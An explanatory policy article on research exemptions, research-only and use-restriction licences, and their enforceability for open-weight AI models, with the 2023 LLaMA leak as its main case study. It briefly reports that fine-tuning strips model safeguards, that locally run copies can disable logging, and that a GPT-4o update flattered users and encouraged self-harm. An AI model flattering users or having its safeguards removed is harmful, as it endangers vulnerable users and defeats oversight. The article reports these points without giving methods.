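# Research exemptions for AI models whose weights anyone can copy

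## Research exemptions and the problem of identical copies

A research exemption is a provision in a law, a licence or an export rule that relaxes the conditions on an AI model when its purpose is research. The European Union's AI Act contains one. Meta's 2023 licence for its first LLaMA language model went further and allowed only research, though the model leaked to the public anyway. Such provisions are older than AI. US patent law has a narrow defence for experimental use, and the international rules on whaling allow catches for scientific research. AI models add a difficulty because many developers publish them as files that anyone can download, so researchers, businesses and fraudsters all get the same file.

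### Weights and release rules

A language model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights. They hold what the model learned in training and determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers. They can also change it, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, explained this in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report ordered by President Biden.

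An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence says. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a recent example, Kimi K3, in July 2026. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*, even sceptical observers put it roughly level with the best publicly available models of early 2026. With a hosted model, the developer instead keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests over the internet. People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term traditionally implies more. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. They argue that the weights matter most for regulation, because a stranger needs them to repurpose the model.

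A release rule is any law, licence or policy that sets conditions on making a model available to others. Some are just a paragraph in a licence. The MONITOR Act, a bill from US Senator Adam Schiff, would be much stricter, requiring developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

A purpose-based exemption frees a model from a release rule because of what the model is for. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that bringing some AI systems and models into line with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, and puts fines for violations at up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A university group with one small experimental model could hardly afford that, and a company with a product would also be glad to avoid it.

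### Why research gets lenient treatment

The EU's lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble that the law should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and not undermine research and development. That argument would hold for almost any technology. A second argument, specific to AI, is that outside researchers find faults that developers miss, and they can look much harder when they have the weights. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published claims that open weights let a broad community examine how models behave, identify vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Microsoft releases open models itself, so it is not neutral, but people who worry a good deal about open weights agree on this point. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write mostly about the risks, but they credit the release of DeepSeek R1,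 a Chinese open-weight model, with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists easier study as a benefit of open weights, and use without oversight as a risk.

The case for leniency is good, but it applies only to research, so a rule needs some way to tell research from everything else. Yew and colleagues cite a cautionary example from the security writer Bruce Schneier, in which Japan killed about 330 whales a year under the scientific exemption in the whaling rules. They expect AI companies to find a similar loophole in the EU exemption, which does not clearly exclude commercial research and development. A company could describe work on a future product as research. It could also begin with real research and drift into commercial work, since the same team sometimes does both,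 and datasets released only for research have already been used commercially.

In each of those cases, the doubt is about the developer's own purpose, so a regulator knows whom to question. But once a developer publishes the weights, even an honest one has to answer for what strangers intend to do with them.

### One file, many purposes

Purpose depends on who is using a model and what they are doing with it. One person may study a speech model to learn how to detect faked voices, while another uses the same model to fake one. The file is identical in both cases, and it doesn't change if the researcher later commits fraud. People can copy the file at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies.

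NTIA wrote in 2024 that developers who publish weights "give up control over and visibility into its end users' actions". They lose control because they can no longer withdraw access or moderate use. A developer can delete its weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but people who have already downloaded them can still pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent instead, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. Developers lose visibility because the model runs on the user's own hardware and sends nothing back. Hospitals and banks like this because it keeps their data confidential, but it also helps people who want to hide what they are doing.

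NTIA concluded that the evidence available in July 2024 was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. Models have improved greatly since then, so that judgement is dated, but NTIA's account of how copies spread still holds.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. It cannot withdraw or replace those downloaded copies, whatever problems anyone finds in the model.

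Microsoft has faced this problem twice. In 2024 its researchers released a language model, WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media reported that several people had downloaded and reposted it by then. On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that turns text into long, realistic conversations between several speakers, and described it as intended for research and development only. Eleven days later the company removed the code. In a notice on the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), it said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

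A copy of the larger version was still on Hugging Face in August 2026. The user Vladiussion had posted it under the title *VibeVoice*, with thanks to another user for the earlier re-upload it was copied from. Its description still limits the model to research, though there is no sign that this limit restrained anyone who copied it. The description also refers to the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows nearly any use, including sale, and lists protections such as an audible disclaimer in every recording and a log of requests. Casper and colleagues note that users can trivially disable safeguards that sit outside the weights, so anyone running the copy on their own computer could easily turn off the log.

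### What an exemption can attach to

A legislator who wants to favour research has to write the condition about something, and there are four candidates.

An exemption can depend on who developed the model. A law might excuse university laboratories from safety reports that companies must file. This is simple to administer because regulators have only one developer to identify and contact. But if the laboratory then publishes the weights, regulators can infer very little from its status about the people who download them.

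A research exemption can depend on who receives the weights. NTIA mentions the possibility of giving weights to vetted researchers and not to the general public. This approach has the advantage of assessing the person whose purpose matters, but it loses that advantage once one of those researchers shares the file.

A research exemption can cover a specific act. For example, an export rule might permit a company to send weights to a foreign laboratory only for a safety evaluation. A contract and a transfer record would show what the two sides had agreed. But unless the laboratory deletes the weights when the evaluation ends, it keeps a copy after the exempt act is over.

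The condition can also attach to the model itself. A rule might go easier on a model that lacks some capability, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, because its developer kept that material out of the training data. Of the four conditions, this is the only one an inspector can test with nothing but the file. It also makes the user's purpose matter much less, because a model that cannot help with a pathogen cannot help a student or a terrorist with one. But the model may not really lack the capability, or may gain it later. Casper and colleagues report that filtering the training data has significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some experiments, while one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned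 to remove them.

Real exemptions combine these criteria. The EU's wording covers models "specifically developed and put into service" solely for research, which links the developer's aim to two separate acts, developing the model and putting it into service.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Except where the condition concerns the artefact alone, somebody has to judge purpose from evidence: a signature, an employer, a research plan. Probability theory offers a simple way to measure what such evidence is worth. It works with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

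posterior odds of a research purpose = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that someone is a researcher before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are those odds updated on the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the share of researchers who would produce the evidence divided by the share of everyone else who would.

Suppose 1,000 people want a model and 200 of them are researchers (all the numbers in this example are invented). The prior odds that any one of them is a researcher are 200 to 800, or 0.25, which is a 20% chance.

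| Evidence | Researchers who would produce it | Others who would produce it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a research purpose afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding an identical file | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Signing a declaration of research use | 99% | 95% | about 1.04 | about 21% |
| Passing a check of identity and project | 80% | 4% | 20 | about 83% |

The contents of the weights file don't help show whether someone who has a copy is a researcher. They are the same either way, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the odds don't change. The declaration helps very little, because almost everyone signs it (198 researchers and 760 others). The check helps much more because it passes 160 researchers and only 32 others, so five out of six people who pass are researchers.

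The check is strong mainly because its false-pass rate is only 4%. Halving that rate would double the ratio to 40, while passing every genuine researcher would raise it only to 25. Evidence of purpose is valuable when it is hard to fake, and a declaration fails because lying on one takes no effort. The check also turns away 40 genuine researchers, perhaps those at small institutions or with no institution.

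The result depends heavily on the proportion of researchers among the applicants. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were researchers, the same check would leave about a 17% chance that a successful applicant was one of them. Multiplying the ratios is also valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent. A university email address and a page on the university's website are not, and multiplying their ratios comes close to counting one fact twice.

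The check has a further limit that is particular to weights. The ratio of 20 applies only to applicants who took the check. If an approved researcher passes a copy of the file to a friend, nobody has checked the friend, so the ratio is 1 for an inspector who finds the file on the friend's computer.

Even when someone has modified their copy of a model, the changes often don't show what they intend to do with it. Casper and colleagues want evaluators to test open models by fine-tuning them for harm, to see how well the safeguards hold. A model stripped of its safeguards could therefore belong to a safety researcher or to someone planning to misuse it.

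### Qualification, detection and penalties

Any exemption raises three questions that are easily confused: who qualifies for it, who can detect a breach, and who can be penalised for one. A rule may define clearly who qualifies but provide no way to detect a breach.

Even a condition much simpler than purpose can be hard to check. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Nationality is a fairly clear legal category, but Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Because Anthropic hosted the models, it could inspect accounts and shut off access,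 which a developer that has published its weights cannot do. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes models that people run on their own machines as harder or impossible to monitor.

Penalties only work against people or companies the law can reach. Individual users are scattered and mostly anonymous, but a 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argued that this matters less than people suppose, because a user would have to get a banned model through a platform such as Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. This claim is too strong, since people can also share models over BitTorrent, but it has some force for the largest models. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 before the servers, and few individuals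 have that hardware. NTIA also expected takedown requests to work better against large, heavily used models, which tend to run in commercial data centres. These limits don't apply to small models, and some reduced versions of DeepSeek R1 run on a personal computer.

The article's argument also concerns a flat ban, which a platform can enforce by recognising the file and deleting it. If the law exempts researchers, the platform also has to find out who is asking for the file and why, which requires something much closer to the check than to the declaration.

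## LLaMA in 2023: a research-only licence and a leak

In 2022 and 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, gave the weights of two language models only to applicants it had approved, under licences for non-commercial research. The first model seems to have stayed with those applicants for at least ten months, but the second, LLaMA, was on a public message board within about a week.

### OPT-175B, the earlier gated release

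The first model was OPT-175B, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Meta announced it in May 2022 in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. Anyone could download smaller versions of up to 30 billion parameters, but people had to apply for the full model. Meta considered only applications from people affiliated with government, civil society or academia, and from industry research laboratories.

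On 26 July 2022 Meta reported more than 4,500 requests. It had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. Applicants moved up the queue if they linked to earlier publications, used a university or laboratory email address and described their planned research in detail. Staff then checked each form by hand before sending a download link.

A publication record is hard to fake, but it does not show whether the applicant will keep the file private.

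### LLaMA's licence and its applicants

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in *Introducing LLaMA*. It came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The smaller versions needed less computing power to run. The paper *LLaMA* (Azhar, Touvron and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on most benchmarks.

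LLaMA's access terms were nearly word for word those of OPT-175B. Meta offered a non-commercial, research-focused licence to the same groups of people and promised to decide case by case. Applicants filled in a Google form. The announcement did not list what they had to show, so the OPT criteria are the best guide to what Meta's staff were looking for. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* mentions industry researchers who complained that Meta had turned them down for no apparent reason.

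The New York Times (2023) later reported that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon received more than 100,000 requests. The newspaper also reported that Meta's legal and policy teams had resisted an open release, and that Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, had warned Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that such a release could attract regulators.

The model card, a short document describing the model, gives the licence as a Meta "Non-commercial bespoke license". The full text, Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, let holders copy, distribute and modify the software "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". It prohibited commercial and production use, and use for military, nuclear, biometric and surveillance purposes. The surveillance ban covered research on surveillance, so the licence excluded some genuine research. The same restrictions applied to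 modified versions and to any data the model produced.

The licence was personal, and a holder could not transfer it without Meta's written consent. But the holder could distribute copies for research if the licence text went with them, so a researcher who gave the file to a colleague might have stayed within the terms. The colleague's position would have depended on another clause, under which using the software meant accepting the licence.

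### The leak and the takedowns

A user named "llamanon" leaked the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, by posting a torrent, a link for downloading files over BitTorrent. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to Friday 3 March 2023, as does CyberScoop. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March. The weights were therefore public six or seven days after the announcement. Somebody then proposed adding the torrent to LLaMA's own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, saying it would "save bandwidth".

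Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, started downloading the torrent and found that it would take more than 16 hours. The files already downloaded included a working link to Meta's own servers. Meta had sent the link to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. Presser publicised the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Ninety minutes later, Presser had put a full copy on a commercial storage service and changed a download script to fetch it from there. Presser assumed that thousands of people had used it.

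Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice for its article *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the company stood by its release strategy. Meanwhile, Meta asked websites to remove the files. After Hugging Face received a request, its staff opened a public discussion titled *Legal issue(s)*, where the uploader pointed them to two other copies on the same site.

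A contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub another request on 20 March, 17 days after the date The Verge gave for the leak. The request, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), concerned Presser's repository, llama-dl. Because other users had copied the project, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in llama-dl's network.

Meta's notice relied on copyright. It did not mention research and objected to any distribution without Meta's written permission, so Meta could have sent the same notice to a university or a fraudster. Meta therefore did not have to prove what anyone intended to do with the model. However, the notice rested on the doubtful assumption that copyright protects weights. Lawyers dispute this because copyright covers human authorship, and an automated process computes the weights. Hosts have little reason to argue the point, since US law shields them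 from liability if they promptly remove what a copyright notice identifies.

### The senators' letter

US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They accepted that access to full models helps research, but argued that "Meta should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They also cited a report of people using the model outside research, to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app.

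In the letter, the senators asked nine questions, with answers due by 15 June. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it had used against a leak, and whether it had tracked what people did with the model afterwards. They also requested copies of any takedown notices and asked whether Meta had considered hosting the model for researchers instead of giving them the weights. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

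The criticism was fair on its central point, because Meta had planned who should receive the file but, as far as its public documents show, not what to do if someone passed it on. The senators were less persuasive in calling the release "unrestrained", since Meta had tried to restrict it.

### Alpaca and the research-only term

By the time Meta sent its notice to GitHub, other people were building on LLaMA. On 13 March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from a Stanford University group, described a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The group generated 52,000 training examples with an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, for less than $500. The fine-tuning took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. They acknowledged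 that this test was limited.

The Stanford group limited Alpaca to academic research and prohibited commercial use, partly because Meta's licence for LLaMA required it. Their other reasons were OpenAI's terms and the lack of adequate safety measures. They published the training data and code but asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights. They also put a demonstration online but later withdrew it because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

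Stanford eventually shared Alpaca's weights without distributing LLaMA. It published a "weight diff", a file of the differences between the two models' weights, with code for recovering the full model. Only someone who had LLaMA could use the file to recover Alpaca. Vicuna, another chatbot built on LLaMA, was released the same way. On paper, this limited both models to people Meta had approved, but the method works just as well with a leaked copy of LLaMA.

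The licensing also became harder to follow. Stanford put the difference file under a standard Creative Commons non-commercial licence. The European Open Source AI Index's *Stanford Alpaca* page lists Meta's own agreement as the finished model's licence. Both prohibit commercial use, but they have different terms, so anyone downloading Alpaca would have needed to read both.

For copies of LLaMA itself, the licence term became a request. At least one public copy on Hugging Face carries a notice asking people to use it only if Meta has already approved them and they have lost their weights or had trouble converting them, but nobody checks whether they meet these conditions. A copy with the same notice was still on Hugging Face in August 2026, with ten downloads in the previous month.

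### Why the gate failed

Meta's gate depended on every approved person keeping the file private, so a single leak was enough to defeat it. Suppose each person independently has a probability p of leaking the weights. With n people, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights, which is an invented figure, then 4,000 recipients give a 98% chance of a leak. To reduce that to 5%, Meta would have needed each recipient's chance of leaking to be about one in 78,000. Meta may not have approved all 4,000 by early March, but even 668 recipients, the number of entities approved for OPT-175B by July 2022, would give a 49% chance of a leak at the one in a thousand rate. Better vetting of research credentials would hardly have helped, since a real researcher can also leak a file.

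OPT-175B had nearly the same access restrictions and apparently did not leak. Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology firm to leak to the public. The number of recipients may explain part of the difference, but demand probably matters more, because far more people want a model they can run. OPT-175B's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, and few people had the hardware to run it. According to The Verge, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA ran on one specialised chip that costs a few dollars an hour to rent. Analytics India Magazine reported that within days people had the smallest version working on a gaming graphics card.

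The leaked weights did not identify the leaker. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the leaker had left in the model a unique identifier meant for tracing leaks. Presser's account is more convincing, because Presser used the link that came with the torrent. Di Ferrante's comparison also suggests that everyone received the same weights. Meta could therefore have traced this leak only through the link, which the leaker had carelessly included and which was lost once someone copied the weights without it. Developers can avoid this problem by marking each recipient's copy.

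The people who downloaded the torrent had not applied to Meta or clicked "I Accept". Under the licence, using the model counted as accepting the terms, but courts are reluctant to hold people to terms they had no chance to read, and a copied file may not include the licence. Meta could have relied on copyright instead, with the uncertainty already described, but it would first have had to identify the downloaders.

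The takedown notices made LLaMA somewhat harder to find on websites, but they did not reach the copies that people had already downloaded.

### What the gate achieved

The delay was about a week for LLaMA, too short to be of much use. OPT-175B's ten-month delay was more useful, though it was partly due to the model's size.

The application process also gave Meta a record of the links it had sent out, which a public download would not have done. Presser thought that Meta could find the leaker by comparing those links with the one in the torrent. Meta refused to discuss the origin of the leak with The Verge, so it is unclear whether anyone tried.

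The licence's most lasting effect was on people who had something to lose. Stanford's researchers asked Meta before releasing weights, although the original model was already widely available online. On the day they announced Alpaca, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who was enthusiastic about it, included a section headed "Still not for commercial usage" in his post. A company with lawyers would have been at least as cautious, since a product built on leaked weights is an easy target for a lawsuit. It is hard to measure how many companies stayed away, because firms rarely announce which models they decided not to use.

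Perversely, this deterrence left a refused researcher who respected the licence without access after the leak, while someone who ignored the licence had the full model. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that disregarding good-faith efforts to share technology would "make it harder for people to release things".

### Llama 2 and Meta's releases since

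Meta dropped the research-only condition on 18 July 2023 with the release of Llama 2, which was free for research and commercial use. As evidence of demand, Meta cited more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model. It also made the common argument that outside scrutiny improves safety. Meta counted more than 150,000 download requests for Llama 2 in the first week, more than the figure it had given for LLaMA after almost five months. Some of the increase was due to publicity, but it is consistent with the old licence having kept businesses away.

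Axios noted that the new terms came with a policy forbidding certain uses, such as fraud and harassment. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out also needed a separate licence from Meta. That condition is much easier to check than whether someone is using a model for research, because it depends on the size of a few well-known companies.

In 2026 Meta has moved between closed and open releases. It announced Muse Spark 1.1 in July without publishing the weights. In August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. Amanda Brock, who runs the open-technology organisation OpenUK, called its licensing "markedly different from Llama" (quoted in Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to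 Muse Developers*).

On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). People can download it from Hugging Face and three cloud services. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that Meta gave it extra safety training and judged it within internal risk thresholds. Meta kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). For these models, Meta made its main decision about the model itself, before anyone applied for access.

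Case-by-case permission for researchers survives only in Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for developers, where the company invites researchers, universities and government agencies to write in if the Llama licence prohibits what they want to do. Those who write in may well have the weights already.

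## Licences that forbid certain uses

With Llama 2, Meta replaced a research-only licence with use restrictions, which forbid particular purposes, such as fraud or military use, and permit all others. Most start-ups could therefore build a product on Llama 2 without asking Meta.

A list of forbidden uses does not exempt researchers, and it can hinder their work. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid intentionally circumventing the model's safety measures. Safety researchers do this to test models, but Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found no exception for good-faith research.

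A developer enforcing a list of forbidden uses can also point to an act, such as publishing a fake nude photograph of a real person, that leaves traces outside the user's own computer. To enforce a research-only licence, it would have to show that the user's purpose was not research. Some clauses in use restrictions still depend on purpose. The licence for Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, prohibited spreading verifiably false information "with the purpose of harming others".

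### How a restriction is meant to travel

The best-known licences of this type are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) made the early case for them. Developers who worried about misuse mostly had to choose between publishing their work without conditions and withholding it, as OpenAI at first did with its language model GPT-2. The paper proposed letting anyone have the model if they agreed not to use it in certain ways. Developers could start using such licences immediately, while legislators were still deliberating. Several of the paper's authors belonged to the initiative that promotes RAIL, but they acknowledged that a developer who chooses such a licence must be prepared to enforce it in court or through arbitration.

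Stable Diffusion, the multilingual language model BLOOM and the code-writing model StarCoder all came with RAIL licences. BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to break the law, generate or spread verifiably false information, or predict whether someone will commit a crime. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids using the model for medical advice, among other things.

The developer lets others use, modify and share the model on condition that they respect a list of forbidden uses. Anyone who shares the model or a fine-tuned version of it is supposed to impose the same list on the next recipient, so the tenth recipient should have the same duties as the first. Programmers have long used a similar technique called copyleft, in which anyone who reuses a piece of open-source code must release the result on the same terms.

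*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compared 77 clauses from seven licences and reduced them to 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most covered privacy. Their other restrictions varied, and the paper recommended standard wording to avoid confusing users.

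It also measured how quickly the licences had spread. In September 2022, 209 model repositories on Hugging Face used RAIL licences, about 1% of the total. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24.0% of the 174,163 repositories with a licence. That placed RAIL second to the standard Apache licence by number of repositories, but fourth by downloads. Image generators were the largest group because of Stable Diffusion, so many of these repositories probably held modified versions of it whose makers had kept its licence. This suggests that people pass the restriction on, at least as a label.

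More recent figures for popular models are less encouraging. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which place almost no limits on use. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the 500, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Most Qwen models use Apache 2.0, and Chae and colleagues think that a licence granting such broad rights often overrides a separate policy.

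### Whether copyright protects the weights

A use restriction reliably binds people who get a copy from someone other than the owner only if copyright protects the work. Copyright applies to everyone, so anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission, and the owner can attach conditions. US courts accept this for ordinary software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court treated the terms of an open-source licence as enforceable copyright conditions. A person who breaks such a condition infringes copyright, even if they got the program from a third party.

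Meta's takedown notices for LLaMA relied on copyright in the weights. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think that US copyright law probably doesn't protect weights. The main obstacle is that copyright requires a human author, and a developer chooses the training data and the method but not the billions of individual numbers. The US Copyright Office has compared an AI prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the person who gives the instructions does not decide how to carry them out. A developer training a model seems to be in much the same position. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

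Object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, is the obvious counterexample, because courts protect it although hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a machine translates object code from a program that a person wrote, whereas weights have no such original. The distinction is persuasive, though Chae and colleagues note that there is still no settled precedent.

Developers' other arguments for copyright in the weights are weak. A developer could argue that the weights encode a dataset it compiled creatively, but most developers gather their data by automated scraping, and much of it belongs to other people. A developer could also claim that the model has memorised texts the developer owns, but that would support the authors who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain their books. Copyright probably covers the software that runs a model, but users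 can run the weights with different software.

Even a court that accepted copyright in weights might not enforce every use restriction in a licence through copyright. US law separates conditions, which limit the copyright permission, from covenants, which are only promises, so breaking a covenant is a breach of contract but not copyright infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), an appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A ban on giving medical advice has little to do with copying, so breaking it may not be infringement.

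### Whether a download forms a contract

A developer without copyright can still rely on a contract, if one was formed. People must click to accept the terms before downloading Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official pages, and US courts usually treat that click as an agreement. Courts are more sceptical of terms behind a link, unless the user had good reason to notice them. Users often see no terms at all. Henderson and Lemley found a web page for one of Stability AI's image generators that showed none, and report that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing.

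A contract can also fail because of a doctrine called preemption. Contracts fall under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Without this rule, a company could use a contract to claim rights that Congress chose not to grant.

US courts disagree about when copyright law preempts contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract between two parties differs from a right against the world. In 2022, another appeals court held that copyright law preempted a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius did not own the songs, but it accused Google of breaking its terms by copying the transcriptions. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), California judge William Alsup went further and objected that X was using mass terms of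 service to build a private copyright system.

Henderson and Lemley expect a non-commercial restriction to survive in courts that follow *ProCD*, but it is vulnerable under the approach in the Genius case and under Alsup's reasoning. Bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive because they concern something other than copying. A ban on impersonating real people, for example, protects privacy. Clauses that forbid people to train competing models are the most likely to fail. A licence that bans a narrow list of harmful uses may therefore be easier to enforce than the research-only licence it replaced, at least against someone who clicked "accept".

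### Copies from third parties

Suppose Ann accepts a licence, downloads the weights and gives them to Ben without the terms. The developer may have a claim against Ann for leaving them out. But a contract binds only the people who made it, and Ben never agreed to this one. Copyright would bind him anyway, so the doubt about copyright seriously weakens the developer's position. Courts have sometimes enforced contract terms against later users of software, usually when the terms came with the software and appeared on the screen. Henderson and Lemley think courts are unlikely to do the same for models.

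Companies with lawyers tend to be careful anyway. In *Unlocking the Weights* (August 2026), the law firm Cooley advises clients to investigate the licensing history of any weights that have been modified or obtained through an intermediary. This is sensible, but the history is often missing.

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) measured how often licence texts and copyright notices survive when datasets and models are reused. They started with all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, kept those with at least one "like", and traced the datasets behind them and the GitHub applications that use them. This produced 124,278 complete chains from dataset to model to application. In 28,724 of these chains, all three items were labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). These licences require anyone who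 redistributes the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. A scanning program checked each item for both, counting the licence text as present if at least 90% of it matched.

| Item | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

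Large organisations did no better than individuals. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, only seven had both the text and the notice. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that website design partly explains this, because GitHub users expect a separate licence file while Hugging Face asks uploaders for a label.

They also took the few datasets and models with complete paperwork and checked whether the copyright notice was carried over to the next stage. It was in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model (27.59%), and in 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application (5.75%). The test required the same words in the same order, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so it would have missed a reworded credit. A model may also have no legal duty to repeat the notices of its training data. The low figure for applications is harder to excuse, since they use the model directly.

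The audit did not cover RAIL or other licences with use restrictions, and a developer who makes people click through a list may get better results. But a missing licence text does more harm when the licence restricts use. Most programmers know roughly what "MIT" permits, but nobody can work out from a short label that a model's licence forbids crime prediction. Custom licences can also end up under the label "other", which *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of how licence terms change between datasets, models and applications, had to count as unknown.

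### Who would notice a breach

In January 2024 OpenAI suspended a developer who had used one of its hosted models to imitate Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate, in conversations with voters. OpenAI did not need to sue because it controlled access to the model.

Developers of open-weight models have to wait for evidence of a violation to become public. Contractor and colleagues told licensors to consider how they would detect violations, which is much harder for some forbidden uses than for others. Outsiders can find a website that sells fake nude images because it needs customers, but someone who asks a model on a laptop for medical advice leaves nothing for them to find. A fraudulent email can look identical to an honest one, and even its recipient may not know that a model wrote it, or which model did.

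### What remedy is left

Even a developer that has a valid contract with the right person and can prove a breach generally has to show a loss to win damages. In *Bright Data*, the court also held that X could not show an injury from the copying of posts it did not own. A developer that gives its weights away would have a similar problem if someone used them to make a fake image, because the victim would suffer most of the harm.

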